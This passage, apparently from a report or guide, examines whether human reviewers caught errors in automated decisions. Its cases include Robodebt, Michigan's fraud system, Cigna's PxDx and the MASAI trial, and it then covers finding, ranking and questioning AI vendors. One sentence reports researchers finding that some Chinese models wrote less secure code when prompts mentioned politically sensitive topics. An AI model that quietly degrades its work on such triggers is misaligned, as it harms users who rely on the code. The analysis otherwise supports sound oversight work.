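Removing a review point can also change the law that applies. For example, a UK insurer might stop reviewing every refusal and check a random sample instead. Under the ICO's draft guidance, occasional spot-checks do not count as meaningful human involvement in the decisions that nobody checks. The unchecked refusals would probably be solely automated, and patients would gain the right to have a person review them.

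## What happened when people reviewed real automated decisions

Few organisations have published tests like these on their own reviewers, so most of the evidence from real use comes from public inquiries, court papers, agencies' reviews of their past decisions and a few academic studies. In these cases, review tended to fail when reviewers saw only the system's own data or had little power to act on anything else. It worked better when they had independent information and made the final decision. But the systems also differed greatly in quality, which explains much of the harm.

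Some of the systems were simple rules rather than AI. They are still useful evidence because checking a rule's output is much the same job as checking a model's.

### Averaged wages in Australia and Michigan

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that looked for people who had been overpaid benefits and demanded the money back. It averaged a person's yearly income evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight, so the student appears to have had unreported income while on benefits.

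By late 2016 the scheme had grown from a limited release to more than 20,000 automated notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. To find the error, a reviewer would have had to check when the person earned the money, for example from payslips. If that took an hour per case and each reviewer could do 25 hours of careful checking a week, the government would have needed 800 reviewers.

People identified the problem only after notices had gone out. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, rejected averaging in numerous cases. A ruling could help the person who had appealed, but the government continued the scheme and did not apply the same reasoning to everyone else.

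In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income, according to a summary of the Robodebt royal commission's report. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The commission's final report, published in July 2023, found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not follow the legal rules for calculating income, according to an overview from APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quotes the commission as calling Robodebt "neither fair nor legal".

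IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who took the key message of the Robodebt commission's report to be that "there should have been a human in the loop". That is too simple in one respect, because a clerk told to accept averaged income would have approved the same unlawful debts. The commission also recommended a clear way for people to seek review, plain explanations of automated decisions, and access to the rules and algorithms for independent experts. An expert who read the rule could have spotted the averaging without looking at any cases.

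Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar problem with a computer system that looked for fraud. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a review of cases from October 2013 to August 2015. It covered 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed:

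| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a higher error rate for the computer, 93 per cent, from an earlier review that covered only some of the cases.

These figures do not show that investigators halved the error rate, because the two groups of cases differed. The cases that staff handled also involved contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The computer may also have sent staff cases that were different from the start. The review covered only people whom the agency had penalised, so the table leaves out cases in which an investigator rightly cleared someone.

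The investigators' catch rate could therefore have been almost anything. Suppose the accusations they received were wrong as often as the computer's own, 85 times in every 100. If the investigators upheld all 15 correct accusations and 44 per cent of the findings they upheld were wrong, they must have let through about 12 wrong accusations and caught the other 73, a catch rate of 86 per cent. But if only 44 of every 100 accusations they received were wrong, investigators who approved everything would have produced the same 44 per cent error rate with a catch rate of zero.

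Some of the errors came from data that both the investigators and the computer used. In an interim review of 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed 47.5 per cent. It had originally averaged quarterly wages in 72 per cent of those reversals, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). As in Australia, a reviewer who accepted the averaged figures would repeat the mistake.

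In most of the reversals in the full review, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Wage records show little about intent, so an investigator who speaks to the claimant can judge it better than the computer can. In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone, and two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

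### Polish job advisers who could not easily change a result

Poland's public employment offices used a computerised score to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About 2 per cent were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III, according to the Berlin research institute HIIG. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that people in profile III had less chance of getting help, and that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be in that group.

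The advisers met each person face to face, so they had information that the score left out. But they had to record what they heard by choosing from set answers, such as the 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised them to hide the questionnaire and answer choices so that people could not manipulate the result. This also made it hard for an unemployed person to notice if the adviser had picked the wrong answer.

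The rules made it difficult to change a profile once the computer had assigned it, so advisers had most of their influence before then. An adviser who had learned which answers led to which profile could have chosen answers to get the result they wanted, and the records would show no override. A low override rate therefore would not be evidence that advisers agreed with the system, or even that they had no effect on it.

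In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. This shows that many of the people running the system doubted it but kept using it, although the figures record opinions and don't measure how often the profiling was wrong.

Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court, mainly because parliament had not set out in law what data the system could use. The government later decided to scrap it, so the correction came from outside the review process, as it had with Robodebt.

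### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2-second refusal

The US health insurer Cigna used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check bills for tests and treatments that patients had already received. Software compared the code for each procedure with a list of diagnoses Cigna would pay for. If they did not match, the claim went to a Cigna doctor, who could deny it as not medically necessary.

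ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed refusals in batches without seeing patients' records. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 refusals in about ten seconds.

Refusing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the two months, about 40 hours' work at the average speed.

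Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They say doctors could approve a refusal after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. In a public reply, Cigna says PxDx is simple sorting technology that involves no AI, covers about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks. It also says the process cannot deny anyone care, because the treatment has already taken place, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

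Even on Cigna's account, the doctors had little information that the software lacked. A doctor who sees only the same codes and policy as the software can confirm that they do not match, but cannot tell whether the patient needed the test. One patient, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer who read the medical record overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

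Cost helps to explain why the review was so brief. Former executives said that processing a refusal in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often just paid for cheap tests. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, which it estimated would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals and save about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $135 per refusal. An ordinary review of each claim would probably have cost more than that, but signing refusals in batches made them profitable.

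Cigna's doctors also received monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. The company denies that its doctors had any incentive to refuse claims and says the savings go to Cigna's clients. But a doctor can be under pressure to work fast without being rewarded for refusals, and confirming a batch is much faster than opening a file.

The share of these refusals that were wrong is unknown. A congressional letter to Cigna cited an overturn rate of about 80 per cent, but that figure was for refusals of prior authorisation, which is a different process. Appeals would not provide much evidence either, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal a PxDx refusal.

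The courts have not decided whether the reviews were lawful. In the California case, a judge dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim for benefits in March 2025 but let two others proceed, one for breach of duty under the federal law on employers' benefit plans and one under California's unfair competition law. By 24 August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced almost 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their request for a class action by 29 October 2026, and an earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

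### Child-welfare staff who resisted wrong scores

Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect there, a model scores the risk and a staff member decides whether the county should investigate. A technical fault once made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to compare how staff treated right and wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

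This is unusually good field evidence because the errors came from a real fault rather than an experiment, and the staff didn't know which scores were wrong. They could still consider what the caller had told them and what was in the county's records. Dislike of the model alone wouldn't explain why they resisted the wrong scores more than the right ones.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied the same county. The gap between the shares of Black and white children sent for investigation was smaller with staff making the decisions than it would have been with the model alone. In interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for the model's limitations.

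The smaller gap shows that staff were not just approving the model's ranking, but it does not prove that their decisions were more accurate. Nobody knows what the gap would be if every decision were right, and staff could narrow it by missing children at risk or by investigating families unnecessarily.

### Radiologists in the Swedish trial

In the Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI, the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

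In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, radiologists saw the risk score from the start but first read the scan without the AI's marks on suspicious areas. They then looked at the marks, which the system provided only for scores of 8 and above. The radiologists always made the final decision on whether to call a woman back for more tests.

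For the full trial, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report the detection and workload figures, and Sánchez gives the later results on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds:

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
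| Share of all cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* a 12 per cent reduction in interval cancers, but the plausible range is from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, which it did. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or show how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

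The trial shows that AI helped radiologists, but not that radiologists improved on the AI, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. In the earlier analysis by Lång and colleagues, which covered the first 80,000 women, the AI marked 490 scans as extra high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false. They recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have added 301 women to the 861 whom the radiologists recalled, an increase of 35 per cent. Some of the 301 may have had cancers that the radiologists missed, so the benefit of the radiologists' judgement is uncertain.

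Radiologists also found six cancers among 30,464 women with low scores, from 1 to 7. The clinic would have missed those cancers if it had let the AI clear all these women. At 50 scans an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assumed, the radiologists spent about 100 hours reading scans for each cancer they found. A health service might reasonably decide to spend that time elsewhere, but the reading did catch errors.

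The designers expected the score to influence radiologists, and hoped to use that influence to make them more alert when reading high-risk scans and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. The rate of false alarms stayed about the same. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could rely too heavily on the AI over time, especially if trials show that it is safe.

Fourteen of the 16 readers had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and 12 read at least 5,000 scans a year, so a clinic with less experienced staff may get worse results.

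### Judges with and without a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that judges can use soon after an arrest when deciding whether to release the person on a promise to return or require cash bail. The PSA estimates the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains how the trial lets researchers compare the decisions judges made with the score to those they made without it, and compare both to the PSA's own recommendations.

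*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found in preliminary data that giving judges a risk score had little overall effect on their decisions. There were signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores, which would widen an existing gap between men and women. It made no substantial difference to racial gaps.

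A small effect is not necessarily a bad result. The same analysis found that the PSA's recommendations may be too severe unless a county places great importance on preventing missed court dates and new crimes. If the recommendations were too severe, a judge who ignored some of them may have prevented unnecessary bail. The judge may instead have ignored useful warnings.

Researchers cannot easily tell which, because the decision affects what they can observe. If a person stays in jail, nobody finds out whether they would have come back to court if released. Randomisation makes the groups with and without the score similar on average, but does not show what would have happened to each person under the other decision.

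Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concluded that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Researchers still know little about why some judges follow the tools' advice and others do not.

### What the reviewers had to work with

The cases differ in most of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight:

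| Case | Time for each case | Information the system lacked | Power to change the result | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Notices went out automatically | Little before a challenge | Tribunals could decide single cases | Rulings did not stop the scheme |
| Michigan investigators | Unknown | Contact with the claimant | Probably, but unmeasured | Mass review came later |
| Polish advisers | An interview | The conversation | Limited once the profile was set | Complaints and legal challenges |
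| Cigna doctors | 1.2 seconds on average, which Cigna disputes | Little or none | Yes, formally | Few expected appeals |
| Allegheny staff | Unknown | The caller's account and records | Yes, with approval for some overrides | Unknown |
| Swedish radiologists | About 72 seconds, if they read 50 an hour | Their own reading of the scan | Yes | Tests on women they recalled |
| Dane County judges | A hearing | Facts from the hearing | Yes | Incomplete, because detention hides some outcomes |

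Whether reviewers had independent information explains the results fairly well. Allegheny's staff could compare the score with a caller's account, while Cigna's doctors mostly saw the codes that the software had already compared. The radiologists had no more data than the AI, which analysed the same scan, but that was enough because they had the skill to interpret the scan themselves. Cigna's doctors also had medical skill, but they could not apply it to two codes.

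Reviewers also need the authority to change a result, but having it does not mean they will use it often. Poland's advisers had trouble changing a profile even when they could see it was wrong. Cigna's doctors could change the result but rarely had reason to. According to the EDPS, police in Durham, England, frequently followed a reoffending score, though they had the final say over whether to charge a suspect or offer rehabilitation. Their frequent agreement does not show that they were wrong to follow the score.

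Reviewers seem to need a minimum amount of time. Nobody can read a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, but the radiologists apparently did well with little more than a minute per scan. These cases don't show how much extra time would help once reviewers have enough time to examine the evidence.

The evidence on incentives is limited. Only Cigna's scorecards give much detail, and the company disputes what they mean. Feedback is also hard to assess, partly because it can reach the wrong people. In Australia, tribunal members identified the fault, but those running the scheme did not act on it for years. The main problem was that no one was willing to stop the system.

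### Whether the systems simply differed in quality

A simpler explanation for these results is that the systems themselves differed in quality. Robodebt and Michigan's system made huge numbers of mistakes, while the Swedish AI was very good, so perhaps the reviewers made little difference.

This explains a lot of the harm. In the Michigan calculation, investigators who caught 86 per cent of wrong accusations would still have been wrong in 44 per cent of their fraud findings, because so many of the accusations were false. The Swedish radiologists had much better help from their AI. Even mediocre readers might have done well with it, because the 1.2 per cent of scans that it marked as extra high risk contained more than half of the cancers that screening found in the AI group.

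Allegheny's staff followed wrong scores less often than right ones. Differences in quality cannot explain this gap, because the staff and the model were the same in both situations. The gap must come from something the staff knew or noticed. This is the strongest evidence in these cases that reviewers can catch real errors, although it comes from one county and one fault.

A better system does not make a 1.2-second review effective either. Cigna's matching rule may have been right most of the time, in which case few patients wrongly lost money. But the doctors would still have been unlikely to find the cases it got wrong.

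The Dane County trial casts doubt on the idea that good conditions are enough to make human review work. The judges had authority and their own information, yet giving them the score had little effect. But the trial tested whether advice improves judges' decisions, not how many of the tool's errors they catch. The overall effect could be small even if judges were excellent at ignoring bad scores.

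The two explanations are also hard to separate because bad systems and bad reviews tend to have the same cause. An agency that never tests whether averaging gives the right answer is unlikely to hire enough people to check the results. The choice of cases makes the explanations even harder to separate. Robodebt, Michigan and Cigna became well known because something went wrong, while the Swedish trial took place in a clinic that had agreed to careful measurement. Reviews that worked or failed without attracting attention are mostly missing from the evidence.

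With seven cases and five conditions, many combinations of conditions could explain the results. The evidence is strongest for independent information, because Allegheny offers a comparison within one system and the failures in Australia, Michigan and at Cigna all involved reviewers or notices that relied on the system's own data. The evidence for authority comes mainly from Poland, where nobody measured the errors. To separate the effects of the conditions properly, an organisation would have to keep the system the same and randomly assign reviewers to work with or without one condition. The insurer could give half its nurses the patient's full record and the other half only the model's summary, then plant the same errors in the cases both groups review.

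## Finding, ranking and questioning AI vendors

The Michigan figures suggest that even good reviewers let many errors through if a system makes enough of them. A buyer can have fewer errors by choosing better products, but it first has to know which of its products contain AI.

### Finding the AI

AI is easiest to find in new purchases. The insurer can ask on its purchasing form whether a product contains AI, and the finance department can refuse to pay until somebody has answered. This doesn't work for features that vendors add to software the insurer already has. If an update lets its email program summarise messages, the insurer signs nothing new, so nobody runs a purchasing check. To cover these features, the insurer can ask existing vendors about AI before each renewal, have someone read the update notes, and keep new AI features switched off until someone has looked at them.

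Staff also adopt tools on their own, for example by pasting a patient's letter into a free chatbot. Expense claims show paid subscriptions, and network logs show which chatbot sites people visit from work computers. Neither covers use on personal phones, so it helps to ask staff and promise not to punish them for answering.

The findings go into an inventory. According to RiskTemplate (2026), which sells compliance templates, the AI risk framework that the US Treasury released for financial firms in February 2026 includes an inventory, and work on it starts with finding the tools staff have adopted. Each entry should describe one use of AI, because the same vendor may supply both a harmless drafting tool and a model that affects patients. The entry should name an owner for that use and record what data the AI receives, whom it affects and who reviews its output.

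Few financial firms seem to have a complete list of the vendors that use AI. *The State of Third-Party Risk Management 2026* reports a survey of 173 financial-services professionals, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026 by Ncontracts (2026), which sells vendor-management software. Of those surveyed, 72 per cent were only partly aware of which vendors used AI and 16 per cent had never assessed it, so at most 12 per cent could have been fully aware. Only 4 per cent were "very confident" about managing AI-related risks, and nobody was "extremely confident".

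This seems to conflict with AuditBoard's survey, in which 92 per cent of respondents were confident they could see third parties' AI, but the two companies asked different people different questions. Neither checked the answers against the software firms actually had. "Partly aware" could mean that a firm knew about 95 in 100 of its vendors or only five in 100. Ncontracts benefits if banks worry about their vendors, but its respondents had little reason to understate what they knew.

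### Tracing what is inside

The name on a product often does not identify the model inside it. The insurer's claims product might use one company's language model, run on another's servers, and send scanned letters to a third to be turned into text. These companies are the insurer's fourth parties. It has no contract with them, but a change at any of them could alter its decisions. In the Ncontracts survey, 58 per cent of respondents reviewed how their vendors vetted their own suppliers, 35 per cent assessed the riskiest fourth parties themselves, and 26 per cent did not assess fourth-party risk.

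Customers may not know whose AI model a product is built on. Anysphere, which makes the popular programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). If a customer had asked which model Cursor used, Anysphere could have truthfully answered "Composer 2" without revealing that it was built on Moonshot's model.

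The Cursor case comes from an investigation by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published on 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee, 2026). It concerns American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run on their own computers. The chairs warn that companies can rename such a model and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin.

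Companies use Chinese AI models mostly for practical reasons. *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that Airbnb's chief executive called Alibaba's Qwen "fast and cheap", and that Anysphere said Composer 2 performed as well as leading American systems at a lower cost. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that investigators found companies also valued being able to customise the models.

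Buyers need to ask about both the host and the model, because each creates different risks. Airbnb runs its customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. But moving a model to another server does not change how it behaves. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the investigators cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

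Downloaded models also make tracing harder. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so a search of invoices and contracts would not have found these models. The buyer may also find no supplier willing to answer questions, which leaves the buyer or its vendor to test the model. But a downloaded copy stays the same until someone replaces it, while a model that the developer hosts can change overnight.

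The chairs compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. The DoorDash evidence only partly supports the comparison. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families at a cost of at least $5,000 each. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The chairs also advocate particular policies, including limits on Chinese models in federal contract work. Their proposal for an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product and their origins, would help buyers whatever country the models came from.

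The insurer could also use such a list to check whether the second model behind its review-screen warnings runs on the same underlying model as the first. If it does, the two would probably share some mistakes.

### Ranking vendors

A buyer with hundreds of vendors cannot examine them all closely. It can score each use of AI from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on how much it affects people, what data it receives, what it can do without approval and how hard it would be to replace:

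| | Meeting-notes tool | CV screener | Claims model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on people | 1: staff can correct the notes | 3: good applicants may lose a job | 3: patients may go without treatment |
| Data access | 2: confidential meetings | 2: applicants' CVs | 3: medical records |
| Power to act | 1: writes a draft | 2: decides which CVs recruiters see first | 3: approves requests by itself |
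| Difficulty of replacement | 1: a few days | 1: recruiters can read the CVs | 3: many months |
| Average score | 1.25 | 2 | 3 |
| **Rank, from the highest score** | **Medium** | **High** | **High** |

The rank should come from the highest score. An average would put the CV screener in the middle, even though being easy to replace doesn't reduce the harm it could do to applicants. FS-ISAC, a cybersecurity group for financial firms, uses the same rule in its *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024). The guide scores five areas: the intended use, integration with the business, confidential data, resilience and potential exposure. One high score triggers the most thorough set of questions.

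The insurer could attach these checks to each rank:

| Rank | Example | Checks before purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A tool that suggests slide layouts and sees no company data | An inventory entry, a named owner, the underlying model, and a few questions on data and security |
| Medium | Meeting-notes tool | All of the above, plus where recordings go, how long each supplier keeps them, whether anyone trains a model on them, and a short trial |
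| High | CV screener, claims model | All of the above, plus documents behind every important answer, tests on the insurer's own cases, a tested review point and a plan for replacing the product |

The two high-ranked products need different tests. The insurer should compare how often the screener selects equally qualified men and women, and look at the claims model's error rates among older and sicker patients.

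A tool's rank can change when people use it differently, even if the product stays the same. If nurses start using the meeting-notes tool on calls with patients' doctors, and rely on the notes when they decide a claim, a missing sentence could lead them to refuse the claim wrongly. The tool then belongs in the high rank. The owner named in the inventory should check for such changes at least once a year.

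Taking the highest score can also put too many products in the top rank. In the Ncontracts survey, 43 per cent of respondents classified no more than 5 per cent of their vendors as critical, which is still up to 15 vendors for a firm with 300. If the insurer has more high-ranked products than it can examine, it should start with those that could seriously harm the most people.

### What standard questionnaires ask about AI

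General vendor questionnaires, such as the SIG from the membership organisation Shared Assessments, grew out of checks on matters like security and privacy. RiskTemplate's *Third-Party AI Risk Questionnaire* (2026) says that standard questionnaires do not cover bias in training data, declining performance, rates of invented answers, or notice of model changes.

FS-ISAC's workbook covers some of this. Its vendor questions fall into seven categories:

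- general information about the product;
- data privacy, retention and deletion;
- training, validation and maintenance of the model;
- information security;
- integration with the buyer's technology;
- the vendor's own suppliers;
- legal and regulatory compliance.

Even the shortest version of the questionnaire includes a question about the underlying model. The middle version adds questions on validation, and the longest adds questions on data retention and how the vendor manages changes. A separate questionnaire is for the staff who want the product, which is useful because the vendor may not know how they plan to use it. None of the seven categories specifically covers what the buyer's reviewers will have to catch.

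The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a more detailed AI questionnaire. According to GLACIS (2026), it accompanies a list of 243 controls in 18 areas, and vendors can assess themselves or pay for an outside audit.

The Treasury's framework is voluntary and mainly sets goals for the financial firm itself. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) explains that a firm first answers questions about its use of AI, including AI from third parties, and the answers place it in one of four stages. The number of control objectives to consider rises from 21 at the earliest stage to 230 for a firm that uses AI throughout its business. The objectives on vendors include a process for evaluating and selecting outside AI and continued monitoring of the contract, according to Illinois Lawyer Now (2026). RiskTemplate adds that the framework calls for vendors to disclose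 which AI providers they use.

FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* points out that a firm must know where it uses AI to answer the framework's opening questions correctly, and many firms do not. A bank that overlooks the AI in its vendors' software could place itself in the first stage when it belongs in the second, and so skip more than 100 of the second stage's 126 objectives.

### Five questions, asked badly and well

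A vendor can answer a weak question with "yes" and tell the buyer almost nothing. A strong question asks for facts that the buyer can use or check:

| Subject | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| What is inside | Does your product use AI? | Which features use AI? For each, which model and version does it run on, did you build it from another company's model, and who hosts it? |
| Accuracy | Is the model accurate? | In your latest test, how many refusals and approvals were wrong, out of how many? Whose patients were they, and who decided the right answers? |
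| Data | Do you protect our data? | Which companies receive our records, how long does each keep them, and does any of them use the records to train a model? |
| Changes | Do you tell customers about updates? | What did you change in the model or its instructions in the past year, and how many days' notice did customers get? |
| Human review | Does the product keep a human in the loop? | Which errors do you expect our reviewers to catch? What share did reviewers catch in your tests, and how much time and information did they have? |

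The question about reviewers matters because a vendor's accuracy figure may already reflect the corrections they made. Suppose a vendor reports that 1 per cent of final refusals are wrong, and that reviewers in its test caught 75 per cent of the model's errors. If those reviewers introduced no errors, the model itself was wrong 4 per cent of the time. An insurer whose nurses catch half of the errors would have 2 per cent of refusals wrong, twice the advertised rate.

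A specific answer also helps the insurer design its review. If the vendor expects nurses to catch cases where the model could not read a handwritten note, the review screen should show the note, and some of the seeded errors should involve handwriting. If the vendor has never tested the product with reviewers, the insurer cannot rely on the vendor's assumptions about what reviewers will catch.

### The limits of self-reported answers

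The vendor wants to make a sale, and the person who fills in the questionnaire may work in sales. Even an honest vendor may not know what its own suppliers do with the data. FS-ISAC describes the completed assessment as a "point-in-time" record, so an answer about the model version may be wrong a month later. Its questionnaire produces no risk rating, so the buyer has to decide whether the answers are good enough.

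The consultancy RockCyber suggests labelling each important claim as verified, partly verified or only asserted by the vendor. It treats a claim without a supporting document as an unanswered question, but accepts a written statement that the vendor does not do something. The labels show managers how much of a finished assessment rests on the vendor's word, though they don't make the answers more accurate.

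Many buyers have too few people to do this for every vendor. In the Ncontracts survey, 63 per cent of vendor-risk teams had one or two full-time staff, while just over half of the firms had at least 300 vendors. The main difficulty for 43 per cent of respondents was getting timely and accurate documents from vendors. Lamb (2026) reports a study by the accounting firm Crowe, which found that only 38 per cent of financial organisations had at least one specialist per 100 vendors.

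Suppose a team of two has 300 vendors and half of them use AI. Spending ten hours on each of the 150 would take 1,500 hours, roughly one person's working year. If the team instead spends 20 hours on each of 15 high-ranked vendors, four hours on each of 45 medium ones and half an hour on each of the other 90, the total falls to 525 hours, even though the high-ranked vendors get twice as much time.

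Long questionnaires are probably hardest on small vendors. If a company with ten employees has 50 customers, and each sends a different form every year that takes six hours to complete, the company spends 300 hours a year on forms. A large vendor can give every customer the same document and refuse to answer anything else, so demanding buyers may end up favouring large vendors whose products are no better. Buyers can reduce the burden by accepting a standard questionnaire that the vendor has already completed and adding a few strong questions about their own use of the product.

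## Checking a vendor's certificates, audits and accuracy claims

A buyer that doubts a vendor's answers can ask for documents to support them. AI vendors often send an auditor's report on their security, a certificate or a page of test results. Most of these documents cover how the vendor runs its business, not how often the product is wrong. A buyer usually has to run its own tests to learn the error rate on its own cases.

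### What each kind of evidence covers

The table starts with the evidence that is least useful for judging a product's accuracy and ends with the most useful:

| Evidence | Who does the checking | What it can establish | What it leaves out about accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement in a questionnaire or sales document | Nobody outside the vendor | What the vendor will put in writing | Almost everything, unless figures and a method come with it |
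| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The vendor has an organised way of managing AI | Any minimum accuracy for the product |
| SOC 2 Type I report | An accounting firm | The design of the vendor's data controls was suitable on one date | Whether the controls worked, and whether the model's answers are right |
| SOC 2 Type II report | An accounting firm | The controls also worked over a period | Whether the model's answers are right |
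| Model documentation | Often nobody outside the vendor | The intended use, the training data and the vendor's test results | Results on the buyer's cases |
| Bias audit | An independent auditor | How selection rates differ between groups | Whether the tool selects the right people |
| Independent test | Researchers or another customer | Error rates on somebody else's cases | Results on the buyer's cases |
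| Local validation | The buyer | Error rates on the buyer's own cases | Very rare errors and later changes to the product |

The order would be different if the insurer wanted to know whether patients' records are safe with the vendor. A SOC 2 Type II report would then be much more useful than a test of the model's answers.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To be certified, a vendor must assess the risks of its AI, assign responsibility for them and keep improving its methods, but it sets its own accuracy targets. A vendor could therefore follow its procedures carefully and still sell a model that is wrong one time in ten. The certificate's stated scope may also cover only some of the vendor's products.

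Model documentation can be more useful than a certificate, even if nobody outside the vendor has checked it, because it gives the buyer specific figures to question. Suppose the claims model's documentation reports 97 per cent accuracy, and 3 per cent of the requests in the vendor's test should have been refused. A model that approved every request would also be 97 per cent accurate, so the insurer needs separate error rates for approvals and refusals, and the number of cases each rate is based on.

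### What is in a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report gives an accounting firm's opinion on how a company protects and handles its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these reports. A report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. Many reports cover only some of these areas.

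Processing integrity comes closest to accuracy. But a vendor could show that its system handles every request completely, on time and without corrupting the data, while the model still recommends the wrong decision.

For a Type I report, the auditor judges the design of the controls on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period. Jeff Brown, an IANS adviser, points out in the firm's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that even a Type II report covers only "specific scoped controls" during "a limited observation period".

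Vendors often call themselves "SOC 2 certified" or "SOC 2 compliant". Accountants use neither term, because a SOC 2 report contains an opinion and a list of test results, some of which may be bad. A buyer who only confirms that the report exists will not see any bad results.

The vendor writes the description of its system and lists its controls, and the auditor chooses the tests and writes the results. The insurer should therefore check that the description includes the AI product it is buying. A sound report might cover only the vendor's older claims software because the vendor added the model six months after the auditor finished. The report may also exclude the company that hosts the model.

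### The allegations against Delve

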